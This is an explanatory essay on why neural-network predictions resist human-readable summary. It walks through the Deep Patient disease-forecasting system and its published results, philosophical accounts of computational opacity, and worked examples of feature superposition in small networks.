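# Why machine-learning computations resist human-readable summary, and what that means for trusting AI predictions

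## How a neural network turns a patient record into a prediction

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which people supply examples and a procedure that uses them to find a way to get from input to output. A neural network is one such program, made of many simple arithmetic units joined by numbers that the procedure adjusts. Neural networks transcribe speech, translate text, label photographs and estimate who is likely to fall ill. Anyone with access to a finished network can print out every number in it and check the arithmetic, but even the people who built it usually cannot tell from the printout why one patient got a high score and another a low one. A doctor who receives such a score has to decide what to do without knowing the reason for it.

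Deep Patient, a system for forecasting disease from hospital records, became one of the best-known examples of a computation that resists human-readable summary. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York built it, and *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the design in enough detail that a reader can follow a single record most of the way through. The system is small and old by present standards, so its numbers are still of a size one can picture, but its computation is already hard to summarize.

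### From a hospital file to a list of numbers

Mount Sinai had a de-identified database of about 4.2 million patients. Miotto and colleagues kept the roughly 1.2 million who had at least one coded diagnosis between 1980 and 2014, and split their records at 31 December 2013. Predictions could use anything recorded before that date, and the diagnoses doctors entered during 2014 were the outcomes to predict.

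A patient's file from before the cutoff holds their age, gender and race, along with diagnosis codes, drugs, procedures, laboratory tests and the free text of doctors' notes. A network needs this information as a fixed-length list of numbers, in which each position, called an input descriptor, stands for the same thing for every patient. For the codes, the team used counts, so a drug that appears four times in the file gets a 4 in its position. For the notes, software picked out the medical terms, discarded those that the doctor had negated (such as "no sign of psychosis") and marked those that concerned the patient's family. A statistical model then reduced some two million distinct terms to 300 topics, which are groups of terms that tend to appear together, and the team averaged the mix of topics across each patient's notes. The team dropped descriptors that occurred in more than 80% of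 patients or in fewer than five patients, which left 41,072, and rescaled every value to lie between zero and one.

The list doesn't record when diagnoses were made, so one from 1995 counts the same as one from last month. For laboratory tests, it includes only how often doctors ordered them, so six blood-sugar tests appear as a 6 whether the results were normal or alarming.

Most of the list is zeros. The table for the roughly 700,000 patients in the training data had about 200 million non-zero entries, which works out to about 284 per patient.

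### Weights, hidden units and training

The list now goes into a layer of 500 hidden units. A hidden unit does very little. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number of its own (the bias) and squeezes the total into the range from zero to one. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … passes on

s(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where s(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)).

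Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, weights of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and a bias of −0.3. The sum is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0, and the unit outputs s(1.0), or about 0.73. An input with a large positive weight pushes the unit's value up, one with a negative weight pushes it down, and one with a weight near zero has little effect.

All 500 units in the first layer receive the same list, but each has its own 41,072 weights. The layer thus turns 41,072 numbers into 500. A second layer of 500 units processes those 500 numbers in the same way, and a third layer processes the output of the second. Without the squeezing step, the three rounds of weighted sums would be equivalent to one. The third layer's output is the patient vector, 500 numbers between zero and one that represent the whole file. The units are called "hidden" because their values are neither the input nor the final answer.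 According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, such layers often show no pattern a human could interpret.

The weights were set by training rather than chosen by a person. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, likened a network to a box with millions of knobs. Training turns those knobs until the output improves. Most networks train on examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs marked as showing a cat or not. At this stage of Deep Patient, though, the team used no information about who later fell ill.

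Deep Patient uses denoising autoencoders instead. An autoencoder is a network with two halves: an encoder that squeezes the input into a shorter code, here the 500 unit values, and a decoder that turns the code back into a list as long as the original. In Deep Patient the decoder reuses the encoder's weights in reverse, so it adds very few adjustable numbers. The autoencoder is called "denoising" because the program sets a randomly chosen fraction of the entries to zero before encoding, which is called masking, and then compares the reconstruction with the undamaged list.

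Suppose that masking removes 250.00, a diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes, from a file that still lists diabetes drugs and repeated orders for the haemoglobin A1C test. The decoder can restore the code only if the weights somehow reflect that the code, the drugs and the test tend to occur together. Miotto and colleagues also used masking because it imitates the missing entries in real records.

The program measures the error in a reconstruction as a single number. For an entry whose true value is x and whose rebuilt value is z, the penalty is −[x log z + (1 − x) log(1 − z)], added up over the whole list. It is smallest when z equals x and rises steeply when z is near 0 or 1 and x is at the opposite extreme. The program takes a small batch of patients, computes the penalty, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower it, moves each weight a little in the direction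 that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch. The team trained the first autoencoder this way, then trained the second on the first one's codes and the third on the second one's codes. Only training requires the decoders, so a new file passes through just the three encoders, with nothing masked.

After training, the weights hold a set of learned features, which are patterns such as which drugs, tests and codes occur together. The team did not name these features. Each feature is usually spread across many units, and a network can store more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition.

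### From 500 numbers to 78 diseases

The neural network itself only produces the 500 numbers. A random forest, an older and quite different method, turns them into a forecast, though press accounts would later describe a neural network that predicted schizophrenia.

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers (is the 212th above 0.4? if so, is the 37th below 0.1?) that ends in an estimate. A single tree's estimate is crude, so a random forest averages the estimates of many trees. Each tree is grown on a random draw of the training patients, with questions picked from random subsets of the numbers. Miotto and colleagues grew one forest of 100 trees for each disease, using 200,000 patients whose files had not been used to train the network. They started from a hospital list of 231 disease groups. A practising physician removed those that were too vague or that the records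 alone could not predict, such as injuries. Groups with fewer than ten training patients were also removed, which left 78 groups and therefore 7,800 trees. For each patient, the forests produce 78 probabilities, one per disease.

How much is there to read in all this? The published dimensions allow some arithmetic. The first layer has 41,072 × 500 = 20,536,000 weights and the other two have 500 × 500 = 250,000 each, so the encoders hold about 21 million. A single patient needs fewer multiplications than that, because an input of zero contributes nothing:

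- first layer: 284 non-zero descriptors × 500 units = 142,000
- second layer: 500 × 500 = 250,000
- third layer: 500 × 500 = 250,000

That makes about 640,000 multiplications. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take a little over seven days, not counting the trees. Reading all the weights at the same pace would take eight months.

Each of those steps is simple and open to inspection. Our reader would find that a certain count times a certain weight is 0.0031, and that the total for the 77th unit is 0.62. After finishing the week's work and the trees, the reader might have a probability of 0.64 for schizophrenia, but no single step would contain a reason for it. Any reason lies in how hundreds of thousands of small products add up. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that, for networks in general, an honest explanation would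 trace every firing of every node, and that the trail would be "completely uninterpretable to a human".

### How well the forecasts did

For the test, Miotto and colleagues held back 76,214 patients from training and checked which diagnoses each received within the year, excluding diseases the patient already had.

The team's main measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who went on to get the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. To see what the network contributed, the team also trained random forests on the raw list of 41,072 descriptors and on the output of several simpler methods. One was principal component analysis, which replaces the record with 100 weighted sums chosen to keep as much of the variation between patients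 as possible. Another was a Gaussian mixture model, which treats patients as coming from 200 overlapping groups.

| What the forests received | Mean AUC | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw descriptors | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.084 |
| Principal components | 0.696 | 0.879 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.072 |
| Deep Patient vector | 0.773 | 0.929 | 0.181 |

On average, Deep Patient ranked about 77 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 66 using the raw records. Its AUC was the highest for every disease except cancer of the brain and nervous system. For schizophrenia, its AUC was 0.853, compared with 0.791 for raw records and 0.788 for principal components.

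That gain is real, but less mysterious than the later headlines suggested. A random forest trained on plain counts, with no neural network, already ranked 79 schizophrenia pairs in 100 correctly, and the network added about six more. Guessing scores 0.5, so the forest's 0.791 covers more than four fifths of the distance from guessing to the network's 0.853. Most of the signal was already in the hospital's records in a form that a much older method could use.

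Ranking patients well also doesn't mean that a model can pick out the ones who will be diagnosed. An AUC of 0.853 means that, on average, 14.7% of the patients without a new schizophrenia diagnosis ranked above each patient who received one. If only a small share of the roughly 76,000 test patients were newly diagnosed, which seems likely, that is about 11,000 people. Some of the true cases may well have ranked near the top, but a clinic working down the list would have met a great many false alarms.

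The F-score measures this more directly. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged patients who got the disease, and recall, the share of those who got it whom the model flagged. It stays low if either part is low. With a flag for every probability above 0.6, Deep Patient's F-score was 0.181. For a single disease, that score could mean that 18% of the flags were right and the model caught 18% of the cases or, at one extreme, that it caught every case but nine flags in ten were false. We can't tell which from the published average, but it was about twice the score for raw records.

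The accuracy of 0.929 looks much better but is much less useful to a doctor. If one patient in a hundred gets a disease, a program that never flags anybody is 99% accurate. In the table, the Gaussian mixture ranked patients worse than the raw records did and had a lower F-score, yet its accuracy was higher. A 2018 review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, still described the result as prediction "with over 90% accuracy".

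The choice of test patients also makes the flags look more accurate. Everyone in the test had at least ten earlier entries on file and at least one new diagnosis in 2014. An ordinary hospital population would also include people who get no new diagnosis, and adding them could produce more false alarms but no more correct flags. Precision would therefore fall or at best stay the same, though the AUC could move either way. The team's patient-by-patient test has the same limitation. Over 180 days, the disease with the highest score was among the patient's actual new diagnoses about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for raw records, but the test counted only patients who received a diagnosis in that window.

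Every method performed poorly on some common conditions. For hypertension, disorders of lipid metabolism and diabetes without complications, the AUC stayed below 0.6 whatever input the forests received. Miotto and colleagues attributed this partly to the missing test results. Doctors screen for high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests ordered hardly distinguishes patients who have these conditions from those who don't. This is one case where the researchers could explain what the system did, and they based the explanation on the list of inputs without examining the network's weights.

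The counts also make a high score hard to interpret. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so the score may reflect an illness on its way or a doctor who is already looking for one. The published results are not enough to tell which. The second explanation is plausible, since NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model May Help Predict Onset of Schizophrenia After Early Psychosis* describes a later model whose most predictive inputs were about how often people used health services. In addition, all the patients used for training and testing in the 2016 study came from one hospital system, and the team left trials on other institutions' records to future work.

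### How Deep Patient became the standard black box

Miotto and colleagues, who built the system, wrote that what neural networks learn is "not easily interpretable", and proposed pairing the system with a tool that would help clinicians see what drove each prediction. Their list of future work included finding out what rules the algorithm had discovered and whether any were new.

Will Knight's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2017, introduced Deep Patient to a wider public. Joel Dudley, who led the Mount Sinai team, told Knight that plenty of methods were pretty good at predicting disease from records, but "This was just way better." That somewhat overstates the published difference, an average AUC of 0.773 for Deep Patient against 0.696 for its nearest rival. The most striking result in the story was for schizophrenia, whose onset psychiatrists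 find very hard to predict. Deep Patient seemed able to predict it, but Dudley had no idea how. "We can build these models," he told Knight, "but we don't know how they work."

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, had voiced the same worry some months earlier, in 2016. He told a reporter for Nature, in a piece that Scientific American carried, that people were no closer to understanding the networks they make than to understanding a human brain. Deep Patient gave the worry a concrete medical example, and the example spread. By May 2017 Knight's article was circulating under headlines such as Boing Boing's *AI has a legibility problem* (2017). *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* (Paranjape, Schinkel and colleagues, 2019) later used the schizophrenia result to explain to medical teachers what a "black box" is.

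Later accounts got some details wrong. Scientific American reported that the system was trained on test results, which it never received, and quoted Dudley as giving the number of diseases as 90, where the paper gives 78. Paranjape and colleagues wrote that there was no way to know what factors the system had considered. The team did know all 41,072 factors, having assembled them, but nobody could tell which ones mattered for a given patient, or in what combination. *Uniqueness of Medical Data Mining* (2019) called the predictions "quite reliable" because they were based on data from hundreds of thousands of patients. But a large training set does not make predictions reliable. Only testing can show whether they are, and in testing the system had an F-score of 0.181.

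Dudley's admission still holds. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) compared building large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, to gardening. Also in spring 2025, Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Urbain (2025) reported the line for the news agency AFP in *Inner workings of AI an enigma*.

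Dudley was less troubled than his most quoted sentence suggests. He told Scientific American that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes", and that he could live with an unexplained model if clinical trials showed it to be safe. He wanted to know the model's reasons mostly because they might teach doctors about disease. Since he could not get them out of the network, he looked for clusters of patients with the same diagnosis and calculated what they had in common. He found links between diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, including a sign that the diabetes drug metformin might protect some patients. But drugs go through trials on patients first, whereas the evidence for Deep Patient in 2016 was a test on old files, in which no doctor had acted on its predictions.

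## What it means to call a computation opaque

Deep Patient is opaque in the sense that people cannot tell why it gave its output, even with full access to its computation. Joel Dudley was describing this kind of opacity when he said that his team did not know how its models worked. People also call a computation opaque when someone has hidden the code, or when the people examining it lack the mathematical skill to understand it. The remedies for these three problems have little in common.

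### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), which is still the usual starting point. First, a company or government may keep an algorithm secret. Second, even public code is opaque to people who can't program. The third kind comes from a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers at once to reduce an error, and nothing in that procedure favors numbers a person could interpret.

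Burrell illustrated the mismatch with two standard teaching examples, one of which is a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person asked why a figure is an 8 will point to two closed loops, one above the other. The network receives a grid of pixel values, often 28 by 28, and multiplies the 784 values by its weights. Training does not divide the job into finding loops, bars and corners, so there may be no hidden unit that stands for a loop. Nor could anyone list what the network does with every possible image, because even if each pixel is only black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

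The other example is a spam filter, which can be far simpler. It gives each word in its vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. Anyone can list the words that count most, but the list may not give a reason that a person would recognize for calling a message spam. A person recognizes a scam by its story, such as a stranger who needs your bank details to move a fortune. The filter only adds up weights, and an ordinary word like "our" may add as much to the total as "dollar".

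Disclosure ends secrecy and education ends a lack of skill, but neither helps with the mismatch, which affects the experts who wrote the code as much as anyone else. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, calls Burrell's paper incredibly influential but criticizes it for never defining opacity itself.

### What the ignorant person lacks

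The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined opacity for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that bears on what they can know from it. In a stronger version, human limits make that knowledge impossible. In both versions, opacity is relative to somebody. The same program can be opaque to a doctor and clear to its author. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that debates about AI often leave unclear whether "opacity" refers to a property of the system or to the situation of the people facing it.

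The definition is still in use. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies it to large language models on the grounds that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output in real time.

A computation is opaque to people when it has too many steps and they can't see how the steps together produce the result. Speed isn't the main obstacle, as the philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), against Humphreys's remarks about speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. Creel's opening example is the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Some physicists there were considering neural networks for the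 sorting, and nobody would be able to reconstruct why such a network had kept one collision and discarded another.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation, any of which can be missing while the others are present. Functional transparency is knowing the rule that maps inputs to outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on a given machine with given data. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same cosmological model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field had not noticed. They had known the rule, but not that the code departed from it. Cosmic rays can also flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, even when the rule and the code are good.

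A trained network is typically opaque in the sense that an engineer can trace the response of every unit, as with Deep Patient, and still not know what rule the network follows.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton made a different distinction, between following a whole model and following its parts. A model has "simulatability" if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It has "decomposability" if each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning. A weighted sum of 41,072 clearly labeled hospital counts is decomposable, but working through it at one multiplication a second takes more than 11 hours. A formula with five anonymous inputs can be worked through in a minute, though the inputs have no plain meaning. Creel's scheme separates these two cases less clearly, since someone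 could write down the rule for either.

Lipton warned that even a meaningful part of a model can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He did not define "reasonable time" precisely, but argued that human limits keep its range within a few orders of magnitude. Researchers still use his terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can work through them.

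### Five hard cases

Publishing every weight of a network removes the secrecy, and many people have the skill to read the file, but the network remains just as opaque. It can later become less opaque. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released a network as a bare file of weights, with 2,721 layers of weighted sums, and asked what input would make its output positive. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) describes how a blogger recovered the hidden message from the weights. This supports Humphreys's decision to tie opacity to a person and a time. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because the weights were all whole numbers, which suggests that somebody designed the network to have a solution.

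A decision tree with 10,000 branches is harder to classify. If the tree is evenly grown, 14 yes-or-no questions are enough to reach any endpoint, so a patient could check their own prediction in a minute or two, but nobody could keep all the other paths in mind. Lipton noticed that a tree can be large even when each path through it is short, and concluded that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Creel insists that following one easy path is no substitute for understanding the whole tree. Both seem right, so it is sensible to call each prediction clear and the model opaque. A clear prediction is enough for the patient, but a regulator looking for unfair treatment needs to understand every path.

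A short program can be easy to understand even when nobody can predict its output. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, repeats this until it reaches 1, and prints the number of steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232, and no known formula gives the number of steps in advance. Yet it is easy to see why the program printed 111, because the rule fits in a sentence and the steps fit on a page. Humphreys's definition gives an odd result here, since the program is opaque to someone before the run and transparent an hour later, although that person has learned nothing new about how it works.

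Computer-checked proofs can be too long for anyone to read. If a program proves a theorem by splitting it into 2,000 cases of a million steps each, checking the steps by hand at one per second would take 63 years without sleep. Creel uses such proofs to argue that slowing a computation down would not make it transparent, because a reader could understand each step but would not live long enough to finish. Mathematicians still know the rule, which is to list the cases and check each one. They can't be sure the program followed it without error, but they can get some assurance by testing the program or writing a second one. Nobody can do the equivalent for a trained network, because there is no agreed rule to check it against.

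A lender might score applicants with a secret five-line rule. A rejected applicant can't find out why they were turned down, and has a more obvious grievance than someone rejected by a published network. But the rule isn't opaque in the narrow sense, because people could quickly understand it if it were published. Creel deliberately leaves secrecy out of her account, which makes sense because she is writing about the trouble skilled users have with their own systems. Burrell's division suits outsiders better, because they may face a model that is both secret and incomprehensible, and fixing only one of those problems would help them little.

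### Whether an opaque model can still explain anything

A psychiatrist may care more about understanding schizophrenia than about understanding a model of it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that it is possible to understand one without the other. In her view, the main obstacle to scientists learning about the world through a neural network is "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

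She begins with a much simpler model, Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighborhoods. Two kinds of actor occupy a grid. An actor moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind, and this repeats until nobody moves. The board ends up segregated, although every actor would have accepted being in a local minority. It makes no difference whether the model is run in a modern programming language or with coins on a checkerboard, or whether anyone knows where a particular coin moved. At first the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. Years passed before researchers found some limited evidence that such preferences are a cause of segregation in real cities. That evidence improved people's understanding of segregation in a way that more detail about the coins would not have.

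Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong. Another predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. When shown five images each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers offered this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones shape both faces and orientation. But the network also picked up grooming habits and profile-picture conventions, which are unrelated to those hormones, so the link is very weak. Deep Patient falls between these two. Medical knowledge guided the choice of diseases, but its failure on uncomplicated diabetes suggests to Sullivan that it partly tracks doctors' decisions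 to order tests. Since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different degrees of understanding, she concludes that the strength of the link explains the difference.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity never varies in it. The Schelling analogy is also weakest on the point most important to the argument. People who lose track of the coins still know the rule for moving them because Schelling wrote it, but nobody wrote the rule that a trained network follows. Sullivan replies that modelers know how they trained and tested the network and have tools that indicate roughly which parts of an input mattered, but how far one can trust those tools is a separate problem.

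A more serious difficulty is that the link is hard to check without knowing something about the inside of the model. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care could have denied them the treatment that kept them alive. To see this danger, someone had to find out that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Sullivan's own verdict on the dating-site network similarly depends on knowing that the network used grooming. Work that reduces link uncertainty therefore often reduces opacity too.

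Much of Sullivan's view survives. A model can be perfectly readable and still not explain the world, as with a printed rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. And no one needs all 21 million weights to judge the link between a model and the world. Sullivan later restated her view to emphasize the higher-level features a model relies on rather than its inner details, which brings her closer to her critics. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she also argues that as the risk of harm from a wrong conclusion rises, scientists need both stronger outside validation and a more transparent model. This presumably applies to predicting psychosis.

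Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions whether neural networks resemble toy models such as Schelling's and treats them instead as phenomenological models, which reproduce a pattern without describing what causes it. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that people who build such models mostly don't draw on the field's theory. Deep Patient fits that description fairly well. A physician pruned the list of diseases, but no theory of disease shaped the weights. If this is right, Sullivan's hope for the model seems too optimistic. Further evidence could confirm its forecasts or turn a pattern it found into a hypothesis worth testing, but the explanation of the disease would have to come from another source.

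### Where Deep Patient fits

Burrell's mismatch is the remaining explanation for why Dudley's team could not say how Deep Patient reached its predictions. The team had the weights and the records and had published the design, which rules out secrecy. Its members had also built the system, which rules out lack of skill.

In Creel's terms, the team could inspect the code and could have logged every step for any patient, but did not know the rule that training had produced. By Lipton's test, the model is too long to work through as a whole, since going through all 21 million weights at one per second would take eight months. Examining the weights individually doesn't help much either. A weight in the first layer connects a named input, such as the count of a drug, to a hidden unit that has no name. From the second layer on, neither end of the connection has a name.

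Sullivan describes a further gap, between knowing how a model works and understanding the phenomenon it models. Suppose someone wrote out the learned rule in plain English, and it turned out to be largely about how often doctors order certain tests. The team would then know how its model worked, but psychiatrists would know little more about schizophrenia than before.

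## How a trained network spreads out what it has learned

Training reduced Deep Patient's error in rebuilding patient records, but that error doesn't measure whether a person can read the resulting weights. Suppose one set of weights keeps each disease pattern in its own hidden unit, with an error of 0.231, while another spreads every pattern over all 500 units, with an error of 0.230. The second counts as better, and training will move toward it if small changes to the weights lead there.

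Some common training methods directly encourage a network to spread what it learns across many weights. One is weight decay, which adds a penalty based on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ten entries in a record always appear together, so any one carries the same information as all ten. A network could put a weight of 1.0 on one entry and 0 on the rest, for a penalty of 1. Or it could put a weight of 0.1 on each, which gives the same total but a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The masking in Deep Patient probably had a similar effect, since a decoder that relied on one entry would fail whenever the program masked that entry.

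### Many weak signals

The average patient in the data that Miotto and colleagues used had about 284 non-zero entries. If each entry adds the same amount to a score, any ten account for 10/284 of it, or about 3.5%. A list of the "top ten reasons" would omit the other 96.5%, and the choice of ten would be arbitrary because all 284 are tied. Covering half of the score would take 142 entries.

Equal shares are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the second-largest contribution is half the size of the largest, the third is one third the size of the largest, and so on down to the 284th. The top ten then carry about 47% of the total, and a list of them is a fair if incomplete account. So a short list can be useful or nearly worthless depending on how quickly the contributions shrink, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone.

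Contributions can also cancel. If 150 entries each raise a score by 0.01 and the other 134 each lower it by 0.01, the net rise is 0.16. Ten of the entries that raise the score add up to 0.10, which is 63% of the net rise but only 3.5% of the combined size of all the increases and decreases. A doctor who saw only the 63% figure would think the case much simpler than it is.

Later systems use far more of each record. The models in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* used data on 216,221 hospitalized adults, with about 46.9 billion data points including clinical notes, or roughly 217,000 per patient. If every data point contributed equally to a score, any ten would account for less than 0.005% of it. Most presumably make almost no difference to a given prediction, so the top ten's real share is likely to be higher, but thousands of others could still each have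 a slight effect.

### Effects that reverse with context

A long list of weak signals cannot be summarized by group when the entries interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. If each entry had the same effect on everyone, one could easily group them and say, for example, that heart drugs raise the score a little and recent check-ups lower it.

Take a made-up drug that requires regular blood tests. A patient with both the drug and the test on file is being monitored properly, and a patient with neither has no need of it. The drug without the test suggests that nobody is monitoring the patient, and the test without the drug may mean that the patient has stopped taking it. A network might score the four cases like this:

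| Drug on file | Test on file | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |

This pattern is called an exclusive-or: the score is high when exactly one of the two is present. The test adds 0.4 to the risk score of a patient who is not on the drug and subtracts 0.4 from the score of one who is. If the four cases are equally common, the test's average effect is zero, and so is the drug's. A table of average effects would make both look irrelevant, although together they completely determine the score.

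No weighted sum of the two entries can reproduce the table. In a weighted sum, the scores for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as the scores for the two single cases, but here the totals are 0.2 and 1.0. Two hidden units are enough, however, if they use a rectifier, a function common in newer networks that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let n be the number of the two entries that are present. The first unit passes on n, the second passes on n − 1 after the rectifier, and the score is

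0.1 + 0.4 × (first unit) − 0.8 × (second unit).

With one entry present, this gives 0.1 + 0.4 − 0 = 0.5, and with both, 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.1. Each unit gives the drug and the test equal weight, so neither unit is specific to one of them.

One such pair is easy to describe in a sentence, but Deep Patient's 41,072 input descriptors form about 843 million pairs. Even the 284 entries in one average record form 40,186 pairs and about 3.8 million groups of three. Few of these combinations are likely to matter much, but the weights include no list of the ones that do. The random forests add more interactions, because a tree that first tests the 212th number may test the 37th only for patients with a particular result on the first test.

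### More features than units

Many hidden units in real networks respond to more than one kind of thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that may respond to city names, date formats, programming terms and people's names. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. If each unit instead had one fixed meaning, such as kidney trouble, a reader could summarize the network with a few hundred named units and skip the millions of weights.

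Superposition, in which features share units, is one explanation for why a trained network spreads out what it has learned. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if a layer has fewer units than features, the features cannot each have their own unit. A case with three features and two units shows how they can share.

Let the three features be pregnancy care, a broken bone and cataract surgery. Each one sets the two hidden units to a particular pair of values:

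- pregnancy care: (1, 0)
- broken bone: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cataract surgery: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three pairs of values, drawn as arrows, point 120 degrees apart. We can measure how much two arrows overlap by multiplying their matching values and adding the results. For pregnancy care and a broken bone, the overlap is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and it is also −0.5 for the other two combinations of features. If each feature had its own unit, every overlap would be zero.

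To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two unit values by that feature's own pair in the same way and applies a rectifier. The totals below are in the order pregnancy, bone, cataract:

| In the record | Hidden units | Totals | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy care only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Pregnancy care and broken bone | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
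| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap produces only negative totals, which the rectifier removes, so the result is exact. When two are active, each comes back at half strength. If the broken bone had been active at only half strength, it would have disappeared. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), who work through the same geometry in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that when all three features are equally active, the units look just as they would for an empty record. No method of reading the units could therefore distinguish these two cases.

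These errors are infrequent if the features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of records, two or more coincide in about 3 records in 10,000. A network that gave pregnancy care and broken bones a unit each and ignored cataract surgery would be wrong on about 100 records in 10,000. If each feature appeared in half of all records, both networks would be wrong on half the records, and sharing units would have no such advantage.

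No unit has a meaning of its own, which makes the network hard to interpret. A value of 0.5 in the first unit could come from weak pregnancy care alone or from full-strength pregnancy care together with a broken bone. The difficulty isn't due to size, since this network has only six weights between its inputs and its hidden units.

### What happened to the toy models

The example shows that such an arrangement can work, but not that training would produce it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it would, using very small networks. Nobody knows the true features of real data, so the team made artificial data in which each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The networks had to compress the features into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct them. Training penalized errors on some features more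 than errors on others.

With five features and two units, the number of features the network stored depended on how rarely they were active. When they were always active, it stored only the two most important. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the rectifier, the network never stored more features than it had units, however rare the features were.

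The team also trained networks with ten features and five hidden units, using rectifiers in the hidden layer. When features were active at least half the time, every unit served one feature. When they were active between 5% and 8% of the time, the five units represented eight features, and every unit served more than one. At rates in between, a network could contain both kinds of unit. These results describe the network with the lowest error out of 1,000 trained for each setting, though more typical networks were often similar.

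Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy geometry was partly peculiar to their toy networks, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work has supported the general idea and revised parts of it. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy networks show that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. The toy networks also prompted efforts to separate overlapping features in real models, including with sparse autoencoders.

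Shi and colleagues point out that a unit can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several features, without any superposition. Suppose one feature sets two units to (0.71, 0.71) and another sets them to (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so nothing is lost. Units can also end up with several features because of their random starting weights, even in a layer with room to spare. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real trained model, so a polysemantic unit is only weak evidence that features are competing for space.

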